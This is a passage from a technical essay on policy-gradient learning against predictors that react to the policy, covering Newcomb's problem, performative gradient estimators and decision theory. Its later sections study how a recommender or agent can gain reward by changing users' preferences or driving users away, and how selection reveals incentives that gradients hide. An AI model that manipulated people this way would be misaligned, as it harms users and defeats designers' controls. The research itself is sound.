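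A critic can also learn only the local slope. *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, 2026) studies systems in which an engineer chooses some feature of the environment along with the policy. The algorithm adds a little random noise to that feature at each step and gives the critic the noisy value as an input. Differentiating the critic with respect to this input estimates how the feature affects the next cost and transition, with later steps held at the unperturbed value. In a simulated network with 271 users, the algorithm placed five relay drones at a total cost that was, on average, within about 0.56% of the cost reached by a method that used the simulator's equations. Substituting $\theta$ for the drones' positions would give an estimate of the response term. But the predictor would have to read a freshly perturbed $\theta$ at every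 step, which rules out a predictor that studied the agent only beforehand.

### Fitting a model of the response

If the log records what the predictor did, the engineer can model its response separately from the agent's reward. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces *performative gradient descent* for this purpose. The method applies to prediction models whose deployment changes the data, such as a bank's rule for approving loans, which may lead customers to open more credit lines. Earlier algorithms for this setting search for performatively stable models instead of optimal ones.

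They assume that the data $z$ follow a known kind of distribution, such as a normal distribution, with a setting $f(\theta)$ that depends on the deployed model in an unknown way. The engineer can estimate $f(\theta)$ from each deployment's data, for example as a sample mean. Written for a reward $r$ instead of a loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r(z;\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[r(z;\theta)\Big(\frac{df}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_f\log P(z;f)\Big].$$

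The first average holds the data distribution fixed and corresponds to the action term. The second is the response term, in which only $df/d\theta$ is unknown. The algorithm estimates $df/d\theta$ by comparing the current deployment with the previous $H$ deployments and fitting the changes in $f$ to the changes in $\theta$ by least squares.

In the running example, $z$ is the content of the box and $f$ the probability that it is full. If $f_t$ is the share of full boxes observed at deployment $t$ and $H=1$, the update is

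$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta\left(-5+10\,\frac{f_t-f_{t-1}}{p_t-p_{t-1}}\right).$$

When the predictor reads $p$ exactly, the fraction is 1 on average and the learner follows the true slope of $+5$. When the predictor ignores $p$, the fraction is 0 and the learner correctly two-boxes. The same code therefore handles both cases, unlike the formula $10p$ from the previous section.

The fraction is noisy if the two deployments are close together. Near $p=0.5$, with 100 rounds at each of two deployments that differ by 0.05, the estimated response is 10 with a standard error of 14. A difference of 0.2 reduces the standard error to 3.5, but a wide gap gives the wrong local slope if the response is curved. Izzo and colleagues prove an error bound with the same trade-off, in which one part grows with the step size and another grows as it shrinks. Their convergence proof assumes a single parameter, a normal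 distribution with fixed variance, and a convex objective. The learner approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but if each estimate of $f$ may be off by $\delta$, progress stops after a number of steps proportional to $\delta^{-4/5}$.

The first $H$ updates follow the incomplete gradient because there are no earlier deployments to compare. In Newcomb's problem, the learner would start by moving towards two-boxing, and those moves would supply the variation it needs to turn around. The same pattern appeared in Izzo and colleagues' pricing experiment, where a seller sets prices for five goods and mean demand for each falls linearly with its price. The algorithm first followed the ordinary gradient away from the best prices, then reversed and reached them. The ordinary gradient goes wrong because it treats demand as fixed. If mean demand for a single good is 4 minus its price,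 revenue is highest at a price of 2, but a learner following this gradient keeps raising the price until it reaches 4, where mean demand is zero.

In a simulated spam filter, the method reduced the loss by about 9% compared with the ordinary gradient, and in a regression problem by more than a factor of ten. The gain depends on how far the stable model is from the best one, so neither figure is much use for predicting the gain on other problems.

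The main obstacle is that $H$ must be at least the number of parameters, so a policy with a million weights needs a million deployments before the first complete update. Izzo and colleagues leave high-dimensional problems to future work. An engineer can avoid this obstacle if the predictor responds only to a few known quantities. If it responds only to $p$, the chain rule gives $df/d\theta=(df/dp)\,\nabla_\theta p$. The factor $\nabla_\theta p$ can be computed exactly from the network, so the data are needed only to estimate the single number $df/dp$. Choosing the wrong quantities, however, introduces an error into the gradient.

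Slow predictors also cause a problem, as they did for LOLA. If the predictor moves only a tenth of the way to its eventual response before the next deployment, the fit captures only about a tenth of that response. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) extended their algorithm to populations whose response depends on both their earlier state and the deployed model, and proved convergence for that case too.

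### Comparing whole policies

The remaining approach is to try slightly different policies, let the predictor respond to each, and compare their returns. This requires neither a model of the predictor nor a network that generalises across policies. Evolution strategies, which score randomly altered copies of a policy, are methods of this kind.

Chen and Huang built their algorithm on such comparisons. It draws random directions $u_1,\dots,u_N$ of length 1 in the space of action probabilities and evaluates the policy a distance $\delta$ away on either side along each:

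$$\hat g(\pi)=\frac{|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)}{2N\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat V(\pi+\delta u_i)-\hat V(\pi-\delta u_i)\Big)u_i.$$

Each $\hat V$ is the estimated value of a policy in the environment that policy induces, including an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the changes in each direction must add up to 0 within each state. The algorithm therefore draws a random vector, subtracts its average within each state, and rescales the result to length 1. The number in front of the sum is the number of dimensions left after the subtraction. The running example has only one such dimension, and without the entropy bonus, a single pair of exact evaluations gives a slope of $+5$ per unit of $p$.

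The update is a Frank-Wolfe step, which moves the policy part of the way towards the best policy according to the current gradient. In each state, the algorithm finds the action with the largest entry in $\hat g$. It then forms a policy $\tilde\pi$ that gives this action all the probability except a small minimum $\Delta$ for each other action, and sets $\pi\leftarrow\pi+\beta(\tilde\pi-\pi)$. $\Delta$ must be larger than $\delta$, or some of the policies to be tested would have negative probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, $p$ rises to $1-\Delta$.

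The gradient error has three sources: too few directions, curvature within the distance $\delta$, and errors in the evaluations, which the formula divides by $\delta$. A very small $\delta$ therefore amplifies noise in the returns. The number of directions needed grows with the policy's dimension $d$. With exact evaluations, the expected squared error is $(d-1)/N$ times the squared length of the true gradient, so a million dimensions require about a million pairs just to bring the error down to the size of the gradient.

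### Chen and Huang's guarantee

Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm reaches a policy within $\epsilon$ of the performative optimum, and describe this as the first such result with a polynomial number of evaluations. The proof requires rewards and transitions to respond smoothly to the policy and every state to receive a minimum share of visits. Most importantly, the entropy bonus must outweigh the environment's response. They write this condition as $\mu\ge0$, where $\mu$ increases with the benefit of regularisation and decreases as rewards and transitions respond more strongly to the policy. When it holds, any policy at which the true gradient offers no improvement is optimal, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a suboptimal one.

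For the running example we can calculate the condition. Dividing all payoffs by 15 puts them in the required range from 0 to 1, and with one step the formula reduces to

$$\mu=\lambda-4\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac23\approx\lambda-3.77.$$

In the original units, the entropy bonus needs a weight of about 57. The policy that maximises reward plus this bonus one-boxes 52% of the time and earns 7.6, so the guarantee applies to a problem whose solution is nearly random. Without enough regularisation, the proof allows an additional shortfall of $|\mu|$ per state. With no bonus, this shortfall is 3.77, on a scale where the best and worst policies differ by 0.33. The regularisation condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the exact gradient leads to one-boxing here without any bonus.

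The method needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ updates with about $\epsilon^{-2}$ pairs each, so the number of policy evaluations grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$, up to a logarithm. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the evaluations by about 16. The theorem also requires each evaluation to be accurate to about $\epsilon^2$. If that accuracy comes from averaging independent runs, each evaluation takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ runs, and the total number of runs grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$. The analysis allows for the case where all the evaluation errors have the same sign, so independent noise should require fewer runs than this in practice.

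Chen and Huang's experiment has 5 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it, and the transitions also depend on the policy. They ran 401 updates with 1,000 pairs each, or about 800,000 evaluations in total, and compared the result with repeated retraining. Both methods started from the uniform policy. Retraining stayed there, while their algorithm improved the return both with and without the entropy bonus.

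The design makes this evidence weaker than it appears. Chen and Huang calculated the values from the known equations of the environment, so the evaluations lacked the noise of real runs. The policy space has only 15 dimensions, and 15 exact pairs, one per dimension, would have given a gradient at least as good as 1,000 random pairs. The experiment also violates the theorem's condition. With $\lambda=0.5$, the positive part of $\mu$ is at most 2, and the rewards' response alone subtracts at least 80,000. A larger $\lambda$ wouldn't help, because it also magnifies the part of the formula that reflects changing transitions.

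The starting point, the uniform policy, is also awkward. Every state gives the same reward there, and moving a little probability from one action to another changes the average reward only to second order, so the true gradient is zero. A learner with a perfect response term would get stuck there, as retraining does. Chen and Huang's algorithm can leave because a Frank-Wolfe step depends on which entry of the estimated gradient is largest, however small that entry is. A numerical residue is enough to choose an action, and the environment then rewards the agent for taking that action more often. Including the bonus, the uniform policy has a value of 18.9, while always taking the same action has a value of 20. The uniform policy is thus an example of a zero-gradient policy that isn't optimal, which can occur when $\mu$ is negative.

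### Choosing a method

| | Policy-conditioned critic | Performative gradient descent | Two-point differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to record | Policy and return | Policy, return and what the predictor did | Return of each tested policy |
| Knowledge of the predictor | None | The kind of distribution its response follows | None |
| Main cost | Many policies before the first update | One deployment per update, after the first $H$ | $2N$ deployments per update |
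| Main source of bias | Errors of the fitted network, especially far from its data | Wrong distribution, or curvature between deployments | Curvature within the distance $\delta$ |
| Many parameters | Possible with a fingerprint | At least one past deployment per parameter | Noise grows with the number of dimensions |
| Jump in the response | Smooths it out | Slope of zero, then a huge one | Finds it only within the distance $\delta$ |

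The earlier threshold predictor, which fills the box exactly when $p$ is at least 0.5, illustrates the last row. The best policy against it is $p=0.5$, which earns 12.5. A two-point learner that moves $p$ by 0.1 in each direction measures a slope of $+45$ when the jump lies between its two test policies, and $-5$ elsewhere. If it starts above 0.4, it settles near $p=0.6$ and earns about 12. If it starts below 0.4, neither test policy reaches the threshold, and it learns to two-box. With a distance of 0.01, it could settle closer to the best policy, but it would miss the jump from almost every starting point below 0.5.

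Performative gradient descent behaves less predictably. While its recent deployments lie on one side of the threshold, it estimates a response term of zero. When one deployment is at 0.51 and the next at 0.49, it estimates a response term of 500 and moves the policy far back towards one-boxing. A straight line fitted to returns from evenly spread policies has a slope of $+10$ and leads to always one-boxing, which earns 10. A flexible network would do better near the jump, but its predicted return would still slope downwards far below it, so the engineer should start the ascent from several policies and keep the one with the best measured return.

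A policy with one or two adjustable quantities is easier to optimize without gradients. Running the eleven policies $p=0,0.1,\dots,1$ and choosing the best would find the optimum in both the smooth and the threshold version, given enough rounds at each. With up to a few dozen quantities, two-point differences are probably the safest choice, because they assume the least about the predictor. Performative gradient descent needs fewer deployments if the response is smooth and the log includes the forecasts.

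No method here gives an unbiased estimate for a large neural network without a lot of data or computation. The most promising approach is to find a few features of behaviour that the predictor plausibly responds to, estimate its response to them, and use the chain rule to get the gradient with respect to the weights. If the predictor and the agent share no randomness, the ordinary score-function estimator can still estimate the action term. In that case, an engineer who can show the predictor a different policy from the one that acts can hold the acting policy fixed and vary only the policy shown.

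## Deciding whether the learner should respond to the predictor

If an environment depends directly on $\theta$, the score-function estimator of $\nabla J(\theta)$ is biased. This follows from the product rule, and neither side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem has a reason to deny it. People do disagree about whether a learner should maximize $J(\theta)$ at all. Some philosophers hold that $J$ gives an agent credit for money that its act did nothing to bring about. A designer may also have a practical reason to leave out the response term, because a system that gains from people's reactions to its policy has an incentive to steer them.

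### The designer's position

Whoever trains the agent sets $\theta$ before the predictor reads it, so their choice of $\theta$ causally affects the forecast. Even a designer who follows causal decision theory should therefore build an agent that one-boxes.

This argument holds only if the parameters stay in use after the predictor has read them. Suppose the predictor refreshes its copy of the agent only once, after $n$ of the $H$ remaining rounds. Permanently raising $p$ by one unit lowers the reward by 5 in every round and raises it by 10 in each of the $H-n$ rounds after the refresh. The total change is $5H-10n$, which is positive only if the refresh comes in the first half. A designer who can retrain at any time does better by raising $p$ just before the refresh and lowering it right afterwards. Lowering it follows the two-boxer's reasoning that the forecast has already been made. If the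 predictor refreshes often and without warning, this strategy stops working, and the designer again has to choose one policy and accept the forecast it produces.

### The reply from causal decision theory

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a rational person considers what would happen if they performed each act. In Newcomb's problem, the player would get more by taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the predictor's record doesn't change that.

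One-boxers point out that they still end up richer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis (1981) answers that two-boxers had no million to take when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that anyone who predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis prefers to say that such people are "pre-rewarded", so that nobody thinks the irrational act caused the payment.

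James Joyce's 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* turns this into a conversation. Irene, who is rich because she didn't take the thousand dollars, asks Rachel why she didn't do the same. Rachel replies that she could never have gotten the million, so the thousand was the most she could have had. Rachel may wish she were the kind of person the predictor rewards, but she doesn't think she chose badly.

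On this view, the estimator's $-5$ correctly evaluates the act, and the return falls only because the environment penalises agents for being disposed to act sensibly. Wolfgang Schwarz defends two-boxing even when both boxes are transparent. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's opposing view that one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent.

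The transparent version makes the conflict sharper for a learner too. Let $p$ now be the probability that the agent one-boxes when it can see that the box is full, let the predictor fill the box with that probability, and let the agent always take both boxes when it finds the opaque one empty. The expected return is

$$J(p)=p(15-5p)+5(1-p)=5+10p-5p^2.$$

The slope of the expected return, $10-10p$, is positive for $p<1$, while the estimator averages $-5p$. The best policy is therefore $p=1$, which leaves 5 behind in every round even though the learner can see both prizes.

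Evidential decision theory offers less support for correcting the gradient than one might expect. Lewis accused it of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with his criticism, but they argue that a new case supports it and Newcomb's problem doesn't. They describe two intuitions about Newcomb's problem. One is that it seems strange to consult the probability of a full box given the act, since the act can't affect the box. The other is that a person working out the utility of an act cares only about worlds in which they perform it, and the conditional probability is how likely a full box is in those worlds. Even the second intuition doesn't favour one-boxing when an agent knows its own $p$ and the predictor reads nothing else, so the argument for one-boxing here has to be about the policy.

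### Policies and acts

Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the agent's decision and the sampled action as its act. They borrow the distinction from ratificationism, the doctrine that a rational decision must be ratifiable, though philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. With the distinction in place, one-boxers can be right about the policy in Newcomb's problem and two-boxers about the act. But a designer can train only one agent, and the distinction doesn't settle whether the training should be guided by evaluating the policy or the act.

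*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, gives an example of what committing to the best policy can require. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. In the usual version, the right-hand box costs 100 dollars, and the left-hand box is free but visibly contains a live bomb. A predictor put the bomb there only because it expected the agent to choose the right-hand box in this situation, and it errs once in $10^{24}$ cases. Always taking the left-hand box saves 100 dollars almost every time, so it has the higher expected return unless death counts as a loss of more than $10^{26}$ dollars. But this policy requires an agent that sees the bomb to knowingly choose death.

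At an error rate of one in 1,000, the same policy is worthwhile only if the loss is below 100,000 dollars. Maximising $J$ therefore doesn't generally commit a designer to reckless acts, but it makes the right behaviour depend on the predictor's error rate in situations that training may never produce.

The decision also depends on whose return $J$ measures. A company that sells an agent gains if predictors predict that its whole product line will one-box. But a customer who uses the agent for a single round, after the predictor has read its parameters, would prefer that it two-box.

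### Which decision theory a learner follows

In the comments on Lukas Finnveden's forum post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm will come to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing gets it the money. This claim seems to make the choice of estimator unimportant. In her account, the agent learns to treat taking one box as the cause of the money. Finnveden agreed about the behaviour but described it as evidential. He thinks that model-free learners, which do not build an explicit model of the environment, learn the evidential policy in most or all situations. Kosoy answered that reinforcement learning is causal in one sense, since its model of the world contains no causes of the agent's own actions.

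Finnveden credited his view to Caspar Oesterheld. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) considers an agent that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats actions that were followed by high rewards. He shows that this procedure leads to evidential decision theory.

How far these claims hold depends on the predictor. In the table below, the forecast always comes before the act, and both comparisons of acts treat $\theta$ as known.

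| Predictor | Causal comparison of acts | Evidential comparison of acts | Best policy by $J$ | REINFORCE learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-reading or simulating | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | Two-box |
| Action-reading, $\alpha>0.75$ | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| Seed-sharing | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| Old copy with the current seed | Two-box | One-box | Two-box | One-box |

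REINFORCE agrees with the evidential comparison in every row because the estimator measures the difference between the actions' average returns at a fixed $\theta$. Finnveden's claim is therefore right about acts, but it doesn't follow that the learner finds the evidentially best policy. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work, including Oesterheld's, usually has the learner assign values to whatever it chooses, such as whole policies. The learners Bell and colleagues study choose policies but assign values to actions. At $p=0.5$, "what has worked well" is two-boxing if one compares actions, but a higher $p$ if one compares policies.

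Kosoy's claim fails in the first row, as she said later in the same discussion. A predictor that only analyses the source code and ignores past choices would lead the agent to two-box, and a response to action probabilities would be hard to discover from experience. Her claim is safest for a predictor that learns from past choices, because one-boxing then causes fuller boxes later, but the agent must still be patient enough. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last action, one-boxing gives up 5 now and brings 10 in the next round, so it is worthwhile when the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. If the predictor moves its forecast only a tenth of the way towards each new action, the discounted gain is $\gamma/(1-0.9\gamma)$, which exceeds 5 only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.91.

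Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued to Kosoy that an impatient agent two-boxes even though it would prefer to have been predictably a one-boxer. The same problem arises in the last encounter, where no future reward is left to motivate one-boxing but a predictor with the agent's source code can still anticipate the choice. Kosoy replied that an agent that cares mostly about the present round should two-box, and asked how it could have learned that the predictor would be right the first time. Her question is the more useful one for a policy-gradient learner, because data from one frozen policy can't show whether the predictor responds to $\theta$.

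The discussion also covered XOR blackmail, a problem in which evidential reasoning loses money. In its usual form, a homeowner may have termites, which would cost 1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who has predicted the homeowner's behaviour sends a letter demanding 1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay. Paying doesn't prevent termites, so the best policy is to refuse. But everyone who receives a letter and pays has no termites.

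Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the log records a decision only when a letter arrives. If the blackmailer always forecasts the actual action correctly, return times score averages $+9{,}010$ per unit of the probability of paying. The true slope of expected return is $-990$, so REINFORCE wrongly learns to pay. If the blackmailer instead simulates the homeowner with fresh randomness, REINFORCE correctly learns to refuse. This is the reverse of Newcomb's problem, where REINFORCE learns the wrong action when the predictor simulates.

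Kosoy's remedy is a learner that uses incomplete models and judges each by the return it guarantees. Under a model in which termites strike at a fixed rate whatever the agent does, an agent that refuses to pay is guaranteed a small average loss. Under a model in which paying prevents termites, the agent is guaranteed nothing better than termites every time, because the model doesn't specify whether a letter will arrive. Aryal and colleagues have implemented an agent for single-state problems using one of the methods that grew out of this idea.

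A designer can also change the outcome through the reward. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected value of each action. The overseer's decision theory then matters as well as the agent's. For example, against an action-reading predictor with $\alpha=0.9$, the actual payoffs push REINFORCE towards one-boxing with a slope of $+3$, but an overseer who scored both actions with the same chance of a full box would push it towards two-boxing with a slope of $-5$. Meyer and colleagues, whose learners one-boxed against an action-reading predictor, thought maximising expected utility might sometimes be undesirable. They suggested combining learning with techniques from causal decision theory, and an overseer who uses the same chance of a full box for both actions would be one way to do that.

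### Reactions the designer doesn't want to reward

Bell and colleagues mention a viewer who would like to watch a cat video but hesitates, expecting the site to recommend little else afterwards. The viewer is reacting to the recommender's policy. If the response term were part of the recommender's gradient, training could push it towards a policy that lets people click without worry. Training could equally push it towards a policy that drives away people whose clicks are hard to predict, if that raised the reward, because the response term measures only how the reward changes.

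Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, argue for preventing a learner from acting on some incentives. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training. Designing a reward that accounts for every side effect is an alternative, but they consider it intractable in real settings. Learning the reward from human feedback doesn't remove the problem, because the learner could get better feedback by changing people's preferences.

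Leaving out the response term hides only the incentives that come from reactions to $\theta$ itself. The action term still includes reactions to what the system does, so a recommender trained on long-run returns still gains by changing its users through the articles it shows them. To hide that incentive, the designer must also shorten the horizon. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour, since a system can change people's preferences incidentally. They still often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding the system for keeping preferences fixed, which would discourage changes that come from good arguments.

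### A test for hidden incentives

Their reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma against the agent's own past. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its previous action serves as the other player's move. The reward is

$$r_t=\mathbb{1}[a_{t-1}=\text{cooperate}]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[a_t=\text{cooperate}]-\tfrac12,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. These are the running example's payoffs divided by 10, minus 1, with cooperation as one-boxing and the previous action as the forecast. The policy has one parameter and a logistic form. While that parameter changes slowly, the previous action is nearly an independent draw from the current policy, as with a simulating predictor.

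The learner is REINFORCE with $\gamma=0$, so each action's score multiplies only the reward from the same round. Krueger and colleagues want the learner to defect, because that means the incentive to influence later rounds has stayed hidden. It almost always defected. They don't discuss Newcomb's problem, but this is close to a direct experimental check of the calculation that a score-function learner two-boxes even though one-boxing would earn more. A larger $\gamma$ would reveal the incentive here, because the past self responds only through sampled actions, but no value of $\gamma$ would reveal it with a predictor that reads $\theta$.

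They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward function stayed the same, and each learner still used $\gamma=0$. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated.

Part of the explanation is that selection can work over a longer period than the learners do. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward of the last $T$ rounds. Agents then cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1.

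Population-based training produced cooperation even at intervals of one round, so a longer horizon can't fully explain it. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and therefore tends to receive a higher reward. The average reward of a policy that cooperates with probability $p$ is $(p-1)/2$, which has slope $+\tfrac12$, while the estimator averages $-\tfrac12$. Comparing learners by their latest reward thus includes the response that each learner's own gradient omits.

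Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate, each earning 0. One switches to defection and earns $\tfrac12$, so the algorithm replaces another learner with a copy of it. If we follow the algorithm for a few more rounds, both defectors play against their own past defections and earn $-\tfrac12$, and the algorithm replaces them with copies of the cooperators.

### Incentives that return through pooled data

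Q-learning with $\gamma=0$ and 10% random actions also failed the test in 10 of 30 runs, without any selection. It failed only when it started with a remembered round of mutual defection and a cooperative first state. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

The calculation for pooled critics explains this quite well. The agent averages all its past rewards for each action, and cooperates in either 95% or 5% of rounds, depending on which average is higher. The two averages are equal when cooperative phases make up about 94% of its history, and again at about 6%. Between these values cooperation has the higher average, so the share of cooperative phases rises. Outside them defection does, so the share falls. The agent therefore either settles near 94%, which means cooperating in about 89% of rounds, or ends up defecting. The runs that Krueger and colleagues plotted as failures had cooperation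 rates of about 80–90%. Both action values stayed near $-0.07$ in those runs, compared with about $-0.05$ in this calculation. Failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, though nobody has proved that they last indefinitely.

### Selection as a source of gradients

Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) explains more generally why selection matters. Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback into improvements to a strategy. A system learning to predict can tell from the correct answer which way to adjust, but a system learning to act sees only the reward for what it did, not what an alternative would have earned. Demski calls this the gradient gap. Actor-critic methods fill it with the critic's predictions.

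He considers whether policy gradients can do without such a model. They can assign each reward to all the actions before it and rely on averaging to remove the errors, but he notes that this assumes future actions never cause past rewards. He also suspects that it requires the environment to keep returning to similar situations, and says he is unsure which assumptions are essential. A predictor that reads $\theta$ violates a different assumption, which he doesn't list.

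Demski also speculates that any gradient a learner can obtain encourages some kind of myopia, though he doesn't put a high probability on it. If he is right, gradient learners will often ignore some of their effects by default. He says evolution avoids the gradient gap because reproductive success is a direct measure of the whole organism, though he thinks evolution is myopic in its own way. Population-based training resembles evolution in this respect, as does training several agents and keeping the best.

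Ordinary checkpoint selection is enough to restore the incentive to one-box. Suppose a score-function learner has drifted from $p=0.5$ to $p=0.1$ in the running example, and an engineer tests both versions for 100 rounds each against a predictor that reads whichever version is playing. The earlier version earns 2 more on average, so the engineer keeps it about 999 times in 1,000. Repeating this over many training runs would select for one-boxing, even though every gradient step pushed against it.

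As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the next learner benefits from the previous one's cooperation. In both of their unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with 10 learners and intervals of one round.

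Context swapping works when the environment stores the response, but it would not work against a predictor that reads the parameters of whichever learner it faces. In that case, the engineer could show the predictor the same fixed policy during every evaluation. The box would then be full equally often for all candidates, so selection would favour two-boxing, as the gradient does.

Context swapping also failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, in which a small network predicted which of 10 kinds of article each of 10 kinds of user would click. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Selecting among 20 learners for accuracy every 10 steps made accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, and it slowed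 learning when there was no selection. The copies of the environment become less alike over time, so good recommendations in one may be bad in another.

Some shift is guaranteed in the simulation, and more accurate recommenders might cause more of it regardless of selection. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with larger shifts only above 60% accuracy, and with smaller shifts at low accuracy. This is reasonable evidence that selection can reveal the incentive in a simulated market, but it doesn't estimate the effect on a real platform.

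### Questions to answer before choosing an estimator

- Which version of the policy will the predictor have read when the updated agent acts? If it will still be using an old one, the response term for the coming rounds is zero.
- If the return rises because people react to the policy, does anything the designer values improve? Shorter trips for a car that other drivers no longer cut off are a real gain. A recommender that becomes more accurate because its less predictable users have left has gained only on its metric.
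- Should some reactions count and others not? The response term is a sum, so a designer who can estimate its parts separately may include only some of them. With many parameters, however, the result may not be the gradient of any function, and the usual convergence arguments then no longer apply.
- Will the agent keep learning after deployment? An agent trained with the correction to one-box will drift towards two-boxing if its later updates use the plain estimator.
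- What else in the training process compares whole policies or pools data from several of them? Hyperparameter searches, checkpoint selection and replay buffers can all reveal an incentive that the gradient hides.
- What should the finished agent do in a two-action test where the designer knows the answer? The test should include the whole training process, since Krueger and colleagues' REINFORCE learners passed or failed depending on a selection step outside the learner.
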